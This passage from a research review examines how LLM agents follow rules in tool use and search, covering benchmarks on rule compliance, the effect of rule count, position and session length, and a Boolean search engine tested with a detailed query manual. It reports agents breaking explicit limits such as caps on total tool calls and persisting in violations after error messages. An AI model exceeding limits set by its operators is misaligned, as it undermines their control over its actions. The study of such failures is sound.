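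Agents broke rules about resources and final answers most often. They were better at following the rules for using the tools, such as supplying every required parameter. Among the resource rules, they had the most trouble with the limit on the total number of tool calls. Ye and colleagues suspect that models learn to overlook such limits because training rewards them for eventually completing a task by trial and error. This would fit the habit view, which predicts that a trained habit can override an explicit rule, but they didn't test the explanation.

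Models often failed to correct their violations even after detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. In one task, Seed-2.0-Pro was supposed to call a tool for finding academic papers together with a tool for identifying countries. It paired the paper tool with a satellite tool instead, and the error message named the tool it should have used. Its reasoning was that it had already identified the country, so it called the paper tool alone and got the same error. Without reasoning, the same model also broke the rule at first, but it made both calls together after the error message.

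An agent may therefore fail to act on a search tool's explanation of an empty result. However, the figures cover many kinds of rule, and "search again with these two words" is easier to follow than most of them.

### Why whole-task scores look so low

A score of 18% doesn't mean that the agent ignores four rules out of five. Suppose an agent keeps each of seven rules 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all seven is

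$$0.9^7\approx 0.48$$

So an agent that is fairly reliable on every single rule still breaks at least one in more than half of its tasks. Other rates give these results:

| Each rule kept | All seven kept |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 75% | 13% |

The whole-task rate, which is the share of tasks in which an agent obeys every rule, can never be higher than the rate for the rule it breaks most often, and it is usually much lower. An operator with one rule about search queries would therefore underestimate how often agents obey it if they looked at whole-task scores. In a theoretical analysis of long agent tasks, *StateGate* (2026) shows more generally that if rules are independent, whole-task compliance falls exponentially as the number of rules grows.

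The strict score in CCTU is lower than the share of tasks without violations because the agent also has to answer correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke rules most often, in 86.8% of tasks. It kept every rule in the other 13.2%, but its strict score was at most 9.0%, so it must have answered some of those tasks wrongly.

The share of tasks without violations gives a rough estimate of how often a model obeys each rule. Assuming seven independent rules, DeepSeek's 13.2% corresponds to obeying each rule about 75% of the time. A model with violations in half of its tasks would obey each rule about 91% of the time. These figures are averages over easy and hard rules. If DeepSeek never broke three basic rules, it would have obeyed the other four only about 60% of the time.

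The 48% figure depends heavily on the assumption that violations are independent. If an agent keeps each of seven rules in 90% of tasks and all its violations fall in the same tasks, it keeps all seven in 90% of tasks. If no two violations fall in the same task, it breaks each rule in a different tenth of the tasks and keeps all seven in only 30%. Real results can be far from 48%, as an earlier benchmark shows.

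### Noticing that a rule applies

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests to make 707 test instructions. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules each. Some rules cover the format or content of the answer, and others cover the use of tools, such as a ban on going online. Code checked the simplest rules, GPT-4o judged those that depend on meaning, and the remaining checks used both.

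Of the 15 models, o1-mini followed the largest share of individual rules, 59.8%. It followed every rule in 26.9% of the instructions, just below the best result of 27.2%, from QwQ-32B. The instructions had an average of 11.9 rules each, so if o1-mini's violations had been independent, it would have followed every rule in about 0.2% of them. Its violations must have been concentrated in certain instructions, probably the long and difficult ones, while others had few rules and were easy to satisfy. Assuming independence and working backwards from 26.9% would give a rate of 90% per rule, rather than the actual 60%. The estimates of 75% and 91% for CCTU could be too high for the same reason.

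Models did worse on rules about tools, where the best score was 45.7%, and on conditional rules, where it was 41.5%. "If a search finds nothing, try again with fewer words" is a conditional rule. An agent can break it because it doesn't detect that the condition holds, or because it detects this and still doesn't comply. To separate the two, Qi and colleagues took conditional rules that a model had broken, such as one requiring any output of more than 100 words to include the word "paper". They removed the condition, so that the rule always applied, and ran the test again. If the model now complied, they concluded that it had originally failed to detect that the rule applied.

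In the four models tested, more than 30% of the failures on conditional rules disappeared when the rule was made unconditional. In the rest, the model still broke the rule. This gives only an approximate share of failures caused by the condition, because an unconditional rule is also shorter and easier to read, which may have helped by itself. The result still suggests that a rule that applies to every search is safer than one that depends on what the last search returned.

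Models did best on rules that the prompt conveyed only through examples. Most scored between 69% and 87% on these, far above their scores on rules stated in plain words. This supports including sample queries in a guideline, although Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples from improved tool descriptions did not significantly harm performance.

Qi and colleagues also sorted 50 tool errors from each of the four models into four kinds:

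- using a forbidden tool
- failing to use a required tool
- calling a tool by the wrong name, or one that doesn't exist
- giving a tool incorrect arguments

The first two kinds of mistake were the most common. An overlong search query would count as an incorrect argument, so low scores on tool rules mostly reflect other mistakes. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. A few months later, Opus 4.1 scored 94% on word counts in a much simpler test, and that result is a better guide to how a strong model treats a single length limit.

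### Overlooked parameters

An agent may also overlook a limit because it reads a tool's general description but pays little attention to its parameters. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls this "parameter-blind" tool selection. The benchmark has 1,228 tools from areas such as travel, finance and music, and compares each agent's choice of tools and arguments with a known solution.

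Before the test, the researchers tried out the tools and added what they learned to the descriptions. One tool's original description read only "Get price (symbol)", but by calling the tool they found that it allows at most 50 items per page. That limit is now in the agent's prompt, so an agent that asks for 100 items has overlooked it.

On clearly worded requests, Kimi K2 had the best score for correct arguments, 87%, and the other nine models scored between 71% and 84%. On requests that only hinted at what the user wanted, the best score was 80%. A wrong date or city counts as an error even if it breaks no rule, so these scores are not compliance rates. He and colleagues don't report how many errors were parameter-blind, but they found such errors much rarer in Kimi K2 and credit its training in tool use. If they are right, developers can train models not to overlook parameters.

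In one example of such an error, a user asked about the airport in Zurich, and the agent also called a tool that returns every airport code in the world. He et al. class this call as redundant. The agent could have seen from the tool's inputs and outputs that it couldn't narrow the list to Zurich.

Agents also did worse as tasks required more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five tools. An agent that combines search with many other tools may therefore give less attention to a search guideline, although this result concerns which tools agents chose, not the arguments they passed to them.

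### More rules in the prompt

The most direct test of rule count comes from Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, and uses newer models than CCTU. They wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present and set the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked 160 essays per model at each number of rules. The table shows how often an essay obeyed every rule:

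| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

When writing an essay under ten rules, the better models did far better than any model did in CCTU with seven kinds of rules. Part of the difference must come from the task, because an essay requires no tools and no facts. But the result shows that a recent model can follow ten simple rules at once.

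The decline is steeper than it would be if each added rule were just another independent chance to fail. In that case, with every rule equally hard, Sonnet 5's 93.8% with ten rules would become 88% with 20, 77% with 40 and 60% with 80. The actual figures are much lower, even though the average rule should get easier as the list grows, since Eliav describes the five fixed rules as the harder ones. Extra rules seem to make the existing ones harder to keep. Some of this may be particular to essays, since dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short text. Rules about tone, citations and search in a system prompt conflict less directly.

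The layout of the rules made little difference, except for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eliav presented the rules as formatted lists, plain lines, prose and tables, and no layout was consistently best. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given 40 or more rules in prose or a table, it often returned only a fragment of what looked like its own check of the rules instead of an essay.

### The position of a rule

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested the effect of an instruction's position using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session. One instruction told the agent to begin every new or changed function, a self-contained piece of a program, with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, the agent wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, a cleaner baseline than most studies of obedience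 have. Any use of the comment when the instruction was present can therefore be credited to the instruction.

Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan detected no difference in compliance whether the rule was at the top, in the middle or at the end of a 250-line file, or whether the file had 25 lines or 500. The evidence that file size has no effect is fairly strong, but for position the study only failed to find an effect. The coding task mattered more, and compliance differed by 26 percentage points between two of the tasks.

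Eliav did find that moving the same 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised obedience to individual rules by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. Operators would have to test the placement on their own model. Neither study compared the system prompt with a parameter description, which is the choice a search tool's developer faces.

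### Longer sessions

Agents complied less often as McMillan's sessions went on. With each additional function an agent wrote, the odds that it added the comment fell by about 5.6%. A steady decline at this rate would take an agent from 95% compliance to 89% after 15 more functions, but much of the drop came within the first three or four, and its shape depended on the task. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't set out to test it.

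*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports a much larger decline in some models. In a scripted debugging session, the model read eight formatting rules in its second turn and later had to write a report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but in only 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B obeyed all eight rules throughout the same sessions.

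Gamage concludes that compliance with bans fades while compliance with requirements persists, but some individual rules don't fit this pattern. Mistral still avoided the word "however" in at least 90% of reports, and from the start Qwen 3.5 often omitted a required closing tag. Mistral's compliance faded most for the bans on bullet points and code blocks, both of which are natural in a report on a software fault. This fits the view that agents fall back on habits better than the view that they are generally worse at following bans. A three-word limit is in effect a ban on longer queries, so an agent that usually writes longer ones might also start to break it. Its earlier violations may make further ones more likely, because they stay in the conversation and serve as examples.

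*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes coding agents that stop running tests after each edit, although the system prompt still tells them to. Its remedy is a short reminder when the rule applies. Agents complied noticeably more when the reminder was a user message than when it was a system message, but the paper gives no figures.

### More reasoning

Reasoning before a call helps on average, but not reliably. In CCTU, it raised the strict scores of seven of the nine models, by up to 4.8 percentage points, and lowered those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. With reasoning, Opus 4.1 improved from 52% to 78% on Skripko's rules about the number of commas, but fell from 70% to 62% on those about quotation marks. Its score on word counts was already too high for reasoning to add much.

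Reasoning may help small models more. Taheri, Naaman and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* that reasoning raised the share of correct tool calls from 22.9% to 57.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 74.6% to 86.7% for one with 4 billion. These figures measure whether calls were correct, not whether the model obeyed a particular rule.

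Reasoning can also make an agent skip a simple query that would have worked. One question in CCTU asked where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on a certain date in 2023. According to the benchmark's solution, the lookup tool had the answer under both "Israel" and "Palestine". Without reasoning, Kimi K2.5 tried "Israel", got nothing, then tried "Palestine" and found the answer. With reasoning, it guessed that the clashes had been in Jerusalem. When that search returned nothing, it tried the West Bank, and it used up its permitted calls without trying "Israel" or "Palestine".

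## A search manual tested against a strict search engine

None of those benchmarks has a rule about search words. *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, from August 2026, comes much closer. It gave an agent a Boolean search engine and a manual of about a thousand words, much of which warns against long descriptions like the bridge query. Even so, between 36.8% and 53.7% of the agent's searches had no exact match, though the complete system still answered more questions correctly than versions with ordinary ranked search.

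### The engine, the questions and the agent

The system, Sieve, first selects pages and then ranks them. The agent can combine words with AND, OR and NOT, put phrases in quotation marks, set a range of dates, or tie a word to one part of a page, as in `corrosion[body]`. In symbols, a query $q$ on a collection $D$ produces

$$C_q=\{d\in D : d\models q\},\qquad L_q=\operatorname{Top5}_{d\,\in\,C_q}\;R(d,q^{+})$$

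$C_q$ is the set of pages that satisfy the query's conditions. The agent receives $L_q$, the five pages in $C_q$ with the highest ranking score $R$. The score depends on $q^{+}$, the query's words without those that follow NOT. By default, Sieve merges a BM25 ranking with a dense one. Sieve ranks only the pages in $C_q$, so even a dense ranker can't recover pages that an overly strict query excludes.

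For each result, the agent sees the title, the section headings and an extract of up to 25 words. It then opens a single section instead of the whole page.

The researchers used three sets of questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the hardest, pairs research questions with a fixed collection of web pages, so that every agent searches the same texts.

| Question set | Questions | Collection | Measure of accuracy |
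| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 7,343 | 59,833 Wikipedia articles | Exact match with the known answer |
| MuSiQue | 2,409 | 16,583 Wikipedia articles | Exact match with the known answer |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 web pages | Verdict of a language model, gpt-4o-mini |

The main agent was Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, an open-weight model built for long research tasks. It has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. It could take up to 100 steps per question.

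### The manual's advice on queries

The manual opens with the point that developers often leave out: the engine "matches words, not meaning". It then gives advice on what to type. Much of that advice would be hard to turn into a compliance rate:

| Advice | Could a program check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Search for names, never the question's wording | Partly, by comparing the query with the question |
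| If the question gives no name, start from one or two words likely to appear verbatim in the page | It could count the words, but not judge how likely they are to appear |
| Use AND sparingly, because three or more clauses usually find nothing | It could count the clauses, but "sparingly" sets no limit |
| Don't join two things from different steps of a chain of facts | No, someone has to work out the chain |
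| After an empty result, cut a long name to its one or two most distinctive words, try a wildcard, or search the body as well as the title | Mostly, but only after an empty result |
| After two failed attempts at one name, move to another name in the question | Mostly, by following the names from query to query |

The manual warns about three clauses because each added clause loses more documents, which agrees with the earlier arithmetic on AND. It also tells the agent to pick out a proper name, a technical term or an exact number such as "1897" from a description, and to leave out framing words like "described" and "mentioned".

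The advice on chains addresses a mistake specific to questions that combine several facts. Suppose a user asks where the founder of a football club was born. A query that combines the club's name and a birthplace may fail because no single page contains both. The manual recommends searching for the club, reading the founder's name, and then searching for the founder.

This is a clearer guideline than most search tools come with, but it isn't entirely consistent. It advises the agent to restrict words "tightly" to parts of the page, but searching for a name only in titles finds nothing if no page has that name in its title. The paper's main example of what the query language can do also has four conditions, so an agent that followed the manual's warning about three clauses would hesitate to write it. The query looks for government heatwave plans with one phrase in the title, another in a section,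 a date after 2020, and a third phrase excluded from the title.

### Searches with no exact match

The 36.8–53.7% figure counts searches regardless of whether they followed the manual, because the researchers did not sort the queries that way. Any of the five cases described earlier could occur here. The researchers do report how often the agent used the language's features, but that doesn't measure whether it followed the manual. The agent restricted words to a part of the page in 42.8–69.1% of questions and combined conditions with Boolean operators in 34.1–44.1%.

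On most questions, the agent never combined conditions with an operator. It searched with single words, quoted phrases and plain strings of words. The warning about three clauses therefore covers only some of the ways a search can fail, since even a single quoted name finds nothing if the page spells it differently.

A high zero-hit rate can be a sign of sensible searching. An agent might try a precise guess, find nothing, and try another. The empty result does little harm if the next query is better. The manual encourages such guesses by recommending names in titles, so some of the empty results probably came from following it.

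The paper prints a dozen queries from the logs. The researchers chose them to illustrate the language's features, so they can't show how common each kind was, but they do show that obedience and success come apart:

| Query | Exact matches | Compared with the manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `"Night Shade Books"` | 1 | Follows it: a name alone |
| `FDA AND antibiotic` | 3 | Follows it: a name and one technical term |
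| `EU` | 277 | Follows it, but is very broad |
| `Iraq[title] AND NOT "Iraq War"[title]` | 0 | Follows it: names and only two conditions |
| `Kwesi Arthur debut album[title]`, with dates from 2018 to 2023 | 0 | Adds a description to the name |
| Fifteen unquoted words describing a township | 1 | Breaks it |

The Iraq query is short, uses names and expresses a clear idea, but no article qualified. MuSiQue's collection is small and may have no article with "Iraq" in the title except those about the war. The manual would not have prevented this failure, but its advice on recovery would help with the next attempt.

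The query about Kwesi Arthur, a Ghanaian musician, is closer to the usual problem. The manual warns against including the kind of fact the agent is looking for, because that should come from the page. The agent wanted to find out about his debut album, but few pages have "debut album" in their titles, so his name alone would have been a better query.

### The township query

The longest of the printed queries begins `township established in the 1960s to accommodate migrant workers` and later mentions streets renamed in the late 2010s. The agent didn't know the township's name, so the manual's advice was to start with one or two distinctive words. Instead, the agent entered fifteen words without quotation marks or operators. This is the same kind of query as the bridge query, even though the agent had detailed instructions against writing one.

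According to another line in the manual, the search engine treats several unquoted words as one exact phrase and finds nothing unless they occur together. This makes the query even worse, because it could match only a page with all fifteen words in that order. The agent either overlooked the line or failed to apply it.

The query found a page because that line was wrong. The engine actually joins unquoted words with AND, so they can occur anywhere in the page. Four of the fifteen words ("in", "the", "to" and "were") occur in nearly every long text, which leaves eleven that could rule a page out. If each has a 70% chance of occurring in a relevant page, the page survives only 2% of the time:

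$$0.7^{11}\approx 0.02$$

If the chance is 90%, the figure rises to 31%. The higher figure is plausible for some of these pages, which are often long and averaged 14.7 sections in a sample of 20,000. A long query is therefore more likely to match a page here than in an archive of two-sentence memos. But a long page can also contain all the words by accident, and the match count doesn't show whether this page was about the right township.

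An agent could easily draw the wrong lesson from this success and keep writing long descriptions.

In another log, the question mentioned an unnamed fort that attackers destroyed three years after its completion and that was damaged again in the mid-17th century. The agent searched by name with the query `"Fort Santiago"[title] OR "Fort Santiago"[body]`, which found five pages. It opened two sections, checked the dates and answered correctly. The agent could follow the manual's advice only because it had thought of the fort in Manila before it searched. It apparently had no candidate for the township, and it searched with the description instead. As with the recommended keywords in *A-RAG*, advice to search for names works best for an agent that already suspects the answer.

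### Errors in the manual

The manual's mistaken claim about unquoted words probably didn't cause many empty results. It made the engine sound stricter than it was, which gave agents that believed the claim more reason to keep queries short. Agents that ignored it got a looser search than the manual described.

Other errors could have misled an agent that followed the manual. For the two Wikipedia sets, the manual recommends searching the infobox, the panel of basic facts beside an article, when a person or company has no article of its own or when an earlier search has failed. But the researchers discovered after the experiments that the engine had no index of infoboxes, so a query restricted to them would return nothing. The manual does warn that some collections lack infoboxes and recommends searching the body instead if such a query fails at once, which may have limited the damage.

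The manual also did not explain that the engine treats the lowercase words "and", "or" and "not" as operators. An agent that typed `bridge not open` might mean a closed bridge, but the engine would look for pages about bridges that lack the word "open". For BrowseComp-Plus, the manual wrongly described each page as one undivided text, although almost all of the sampled pages had several sections that the agent could open.

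These errors bear on whether clear instructions solve the problem. The manual was detailed and had plenty of examples, but nobody had checked every statement in it against the software. Some of the zero-hit queries may therefore have come from the agent following a false statement in the manual rather than ignoring a rule. The researchers don't report how many searches used the infobox field, so the number of such queries is unknown.

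### What happened without the fallback

When a search in Sieve matches nothing, the agent normally still gets results, because the engine drops the conditions and ranks the whole collection by the query's words, apart from those that follow NOT.

This ranking only approximates BM25. On BrowseComp-Plus, its top five results had an average overlap of about 0.546 with those of standard BM25. Overlap here is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either, so three shared pages out of five would give 0.43 and four would give 0.67. The agent could still find new words for its next query in these results.

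When the researchers turned the fallback off on BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, or about 53 fewer correct answers on the 830 questions. The agent made more model calls per question, with the average rising from 62.2 to 73.6, but the extra calls didn't make up for the loss of the fallback.

This is the best evidence so far against relying on repeated searches alone. The agent had up to 100 steps and written advice on how to loosen a failed query, and it still did worse than an agent whose engine loosened queries automatically. The result also counts against Doug Turnbull's argument that agents do better with a tool that responds predictably. A strict Boolean engine is very predictable, but this agent apparently couldn't make enough use of that. A stronger model might be able to.

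The comparison with ordinary search is less flattering still. The researchers ran the same agent with the same ranking method and section-by-section reading, but without Boolean conditions. These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Search tool | Manual in the prompt | Accuracy | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean engine with fallback | Yes | 37.2% | 62.2 |
| Boolean engine without fallback | Yes | 30.8% | 73.6 |
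| Ranked search without Boolean conditions | No | 34.9% | 73.6 |
| Boolean engine, with or without fallback | No | No such run | No such run |

With a strict engine and a detailed manual, the agent scored 4.1 percentage points lower than with a tolerant engine and no manual. That gives anyone who can choose the engine a reason to pick a tolerant one or add a fallback. It doesn't show whether the manual helped, because without it the agent might have scored far below 30.8% on the strict engine, or about the same. Finding out would take one more run on the strict engine, with a bare list of the search operators in place of the manual's advice.

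The short extracts on the results page mattered about as much as the fallback. When the researchers removed them but kept the manual and the fallback, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 30.4%. Without the extracts, the agent could not judge as easily which section to open. A low score on a search task can therefore have little to do with how the agent words its queries.

### Nine comparisons with ordinary search

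The strongest sign that the agent could use the query language comes from comparing the complete system, including the fallback, with ranked search. Each pair in the table uses the same ranking method, and the second figure is for Sieve:

| Ranking method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 41.0% → 44.5% | 24.5% → 27.9% | 30.6% → 33.6% |
| Dense | 40.7% → 45.8% | 23.4% → 28.2% | 30.1% → 34.6% |
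| Both | 40.5% → 45.3% | 24.6% → 29.2% | 34.9% → 37.2% |

Sieve scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 2.3 to 5.1 percentage points. If the Boolean language made no difference, nine wins in nine independent comparisons would happen about once in 512 tries. These comparisons aren't independent, because they share an agent and three sets of questions, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. An agent that routinely ruined its searches with overlong queries probably wouldn't have produced these results, even with a fallback, so the agent evidently wrote enough good queries for the complete system to benefit.

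It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from better queries, because the agents with ranked search had no manual, and the manual covers answering as well as queries. Under the manual, the agent should give the shortest answer it can copy word for word from the page, which is what an exact-match score rewards. It should also answer once it has found the right kind of fact, without searching again to confirm it.

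On the Wikipedia sets, those instructions could account for much of the improvement. With both rankings combined, the Boolean agent came across a page with relevant evidence in 94.8% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 95.4% for the agent with ranked search. On MuSiQue, the figures were 95.4% and 95.7%. So Boolean search didn't make the agent more likely to come across such a page, though it may have helped it find the second or third page a question required.

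The Boolean agent did finish much sooner. Its average number of model calls fell from 32.6 to 20.9 on HotpotQA and from 53.0 to 32.6 on MuSiQue. Some agents in the study reached the step limit without giving an answer, and the researchers did not recover the missing answers in these comparisons. An instruction to stop searching could therefore raise the score even if the queries did not improve.

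BrowseComp-Plus is a better test of the searches themselves because a language model judged the answers, which made copying the exact wording less important, and the researchers recovered missing answers for every system. Sieve still gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. The smallest gain, with both rankings combined, was not statistically significant, whereas the corresponding gains on the Wikipedia sets were.

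A test with another query language suggests that a manual may not be enough by itself. The researchers replaced Sieve's engine with one modelled on Indri, an older search system with its own syntax, and wrote a manual for it. The agent saw the same kind of result cards and could open the same sections. It scored 30.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, or 32.3% with dense ranking added, below the 34.9% for ranked search without a manual. The two manuals and engines differ in many ways, so the test doesn't measure the effect of either manual.

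### Other models

The researchers also tested Sieve with two other open-weight agents of similar size, against a conventional setup in which the agent searches with BM25 and opens whole pages. With Sieve, Qwen-AgentWorld rose from 23.3% to 41.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, and OpenResearcher rose from 18.7% to 25.7%. On HotpotQA, both lost less than one percentage point. Qwen-AgentWorld's large gain shows that Sieve isn't tailored to the main agent. But the two setups differ in ranking, result cards and how the agent reads pages, as well as in query language, so the comparison can't show that Qwen-AgentWorld followed the manual better.

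All three agents have 30 to 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models are likely to have, and a leading commercial model might follow the same manual more closely. The much stronger model that Clarke and Smucker used did well with a Boolean engine, but their test used different questions and measured document ranking instead of final answers, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Finding out whether the habit persists in the stronger model would require giving it Sieve's manual and counting its township-style queries.

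## Whether long queries cost accuracy

An agent that can search dozens of times may still find the answer after one badly worded query. Capable agents with a well-configured BM25 engine answer about as many questions correctly as agents with dense retrieval. But the agents in these comparisons mostly typed keywords, and BM25 still ranks texts that lack some of the query's words. The results are therefore weak evidence about long descriptions sent to an engine that returns only texts containing every word.

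### The same agents with two engines

Chen and colleagues ran ten models on BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 and again with a dense engine, Qwen3-Embed-8B. Each search returned the opening 512 tokens of the five best pages. The table shows six of the models, all of which now have stronger successors:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with dense engine | Ratio | Searches per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
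| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 3.0 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 1.5 | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 1.3 | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 1.3 | 23.2 → 21.7 |

Stronger agents' accuracy depended proportionally less on the engine, but the gap between the two engines didn't shrink steadily in percentage points. It was about 21 points for GPT-4.1 and Opus 4, 14 for the three strongest models, and only 7 for Qwen3-32B, which rarely answered correctly with either engine.

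More searching didn't close the gap between BM25 and the dense engine either. When gpt-oss-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort with BM25, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 27 and its accuracy from 4.1% to 21.1%. With the dense engine, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, so the gap widened from 9.3 to 13.5 points. Higher effort also changes how well a model reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more searching.

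Chen and colleagues also searched with the user's entire question, the longest query an agent could plausibly send. These questions are more than a hundred tokens long. With BM25, the first 100 results contained 4.7% of the documents needed as evidence, while GPT-5 found 61.7% of those documents after seeing at most about 116 results over its 23 searches. With the dense engine, the first 100 results for the full question contained 47.7%, and GPT-5 found 79.0%.

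Pasting the question therefore lowers accuracy a lot on BM25 and much less on a dense engine. The difference comes partly from query length and partly from GPT-5 using names from early results in later searches. The BM25 engine also had a fault unrelated to the queries.

### A badly configured keyword engine

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found that the BM25 settings in this benchmark suited short texts, whereas its pages average thousands of words. The defaults were 0.9 for $k_1$, which governs repeated words, and 0.4 for $b$, the correction for length. Settings of 10 and 1 worked much better, and the BM25 formula shows how much they change:

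| Comparison for one query word | Default settings | Better settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mention on an average page, against one on a page ten times as long | 2.7 times the credit | 9.2 times |
| Ten mentions on an average page, against one | 1.7 times the credit | 5.5 times |

Under BM25's default settings, a very long page that mentions each query word once can outrank a shorter page about the subject. The better settings raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with BM25 from 25.9% to 50.6%. The same agent scored 42.1% with Qwen3-Embed-8B.

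Meng and colleagues chose these settings using the benchmark's own questions, which favors BM25. But they got a similar result without tuning when they cut the pages into passages of at most 250 words, with BM25 scoring 57.2% and the dense engine 41.7%. So the original gap is poor evidence that agents' queries don't suit keyword search.

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) asked whether keyword search is enough for a capable agent. Their agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 results and shows the first five. The second pages through the stored results without a new search, and the third opens a document. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini answered 74.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. The original agent, graded by the same judge, scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense engine. With GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini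 reached 83.1%.

Better BM25 settings alone could account for much of the improvement. On 100 of the questions, they raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82% with everything else in Pi-Serini unchanged. Many of the remaining failures seem to happen after the search. GPT-5.5's stored results contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but it looked at extracts from only 73.6% of them.

### What Pi-Serini's agents typed

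Pi-Serini's prompt tells the agent to "prefer short lexical searches over long natural-language rewrites", so its results don't show that long queries are harmless. Hsu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents followed this instruction, but they printed the searches that two models made for one question, about a singer's interview.

GPT-5.5 began with a thirteen-word query:

`"eclectic" "social media is dangerous" "best way to connect" interview November 2019 artist`

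This search isn't short, though the prompt doesn't define "short". It consists of phrases that might occur in the interview, so it is closer to keyword search than the bridge query is. It returned nothing useful, and GPT-5.5 later found the singer by working out her home town from another clue.

Claude Opus 4.7 mostly used shorter queries, such as `"Renato Paris" biography born`, but it had settled on the wrong musician after its first search and kept searching for him. Hsu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate this mistake, which a word limit wouldn't prevent.

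### Keyword queries on a dense engine

In one test, BM25 was much better than two dense search engines at finding a scientific paper from a question describing it. For *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 questions that each describe one paper and 600 open-ended ones. They had an open-source research agent called DR Tulu search a fixed collection for answers. When each search returned ten papers, DR Tulu found the right one for 81.2% of the first group with BM25, and for 63.0% and 49.3% with the dense engines. On the open-ended questions, it scored 30.7% with BM25 and 33.0% with the better dense engine.

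DR Tulu writes keyword queries like `RetinaQA ACL authors arXiv 2403.10849 GrailQA s-expression`. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the dense engines' poor performance to this style, because those engines were trained on natural-language queries. That would be the reverse of the bridge query's problem, since here a keyword query is sent to an engine suited to descriptions. Keyword queries can also be long. One of DR Tulu's had fifteen words, including the full title of a paper.

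A second agent, SearchR1-32B, makes the mismatch a less convincing explanation. It wrote natural-language queries, yet BM25 still found the right paper about twice as often as the better dense engine. These are the results with five papers per search:

| Agent | Style of query | Searches per question | BM25 | gte-Qwen2 (dense) | ReasonIR (dense) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu | Keywords | 4.8 to 8.8 | 75.8% | 46.9% | 38.7% |
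| SearchR1-32B | Natural language | 1.2 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 12.9% |

The length of the papers probably matters more. They average about 13,400 tokens, and the dense engines had to represent each one with a single vector.

Natural-language queries can also work on BM25 even when an agent searches only about once, as SearchR1-32B does. Its score was less than half of DR Tulu's, but the two agents differ in their models and number of searches as well as their query wording, so the wording's effect on accuracy is unknown.

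Hu and colleagues suggest that dense retrieval did better on BrowseComp-Plus partly because agents there wrote natural-language queries. The queries that Meng and colleagues quote from that benchmark don't support this, although they came from other models. They include the keyword query `"Man United" "4-1" "90+4"`. The unsuitable BM25 settings are a simpler explanation.

### Rewriting the query and nothing else

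Meng and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly than a comparison of engines can. They intercepted the queries that gpt-oss-20b wrote during its research, had a second copy of the model rewrite each one as a natural-language question, and sent that question to the engine instead. In one version, the rewriter also saw the agent's latest reasoning, because a few keywords may not show what the agent is looking for.

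Rewriting the agent's keyword queries as full questions significantly improved neural retrieval and re-ranking, in which a model reorders the first results. The agent could search as often without the rewriting as with it, so repeated searching had not made up for the unsuitable wording. This is the strongest evidence here that wording matters even when an agent can search repeatedly. But these engines work better with questions, so the result doesn't show how much an agent would gain from shorter queries on a keyword engine.

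Longer input doesn't always help a dense engine. *AgentIR* (2026) trained one to use the agent's reasoning along with its query, and the agent's accuracy rose by 17.6 percentage points to 66.3%. Some of that gain may have come from the training. Expanding the query instead with model-generated text that the right document might contain appeared ineffective.

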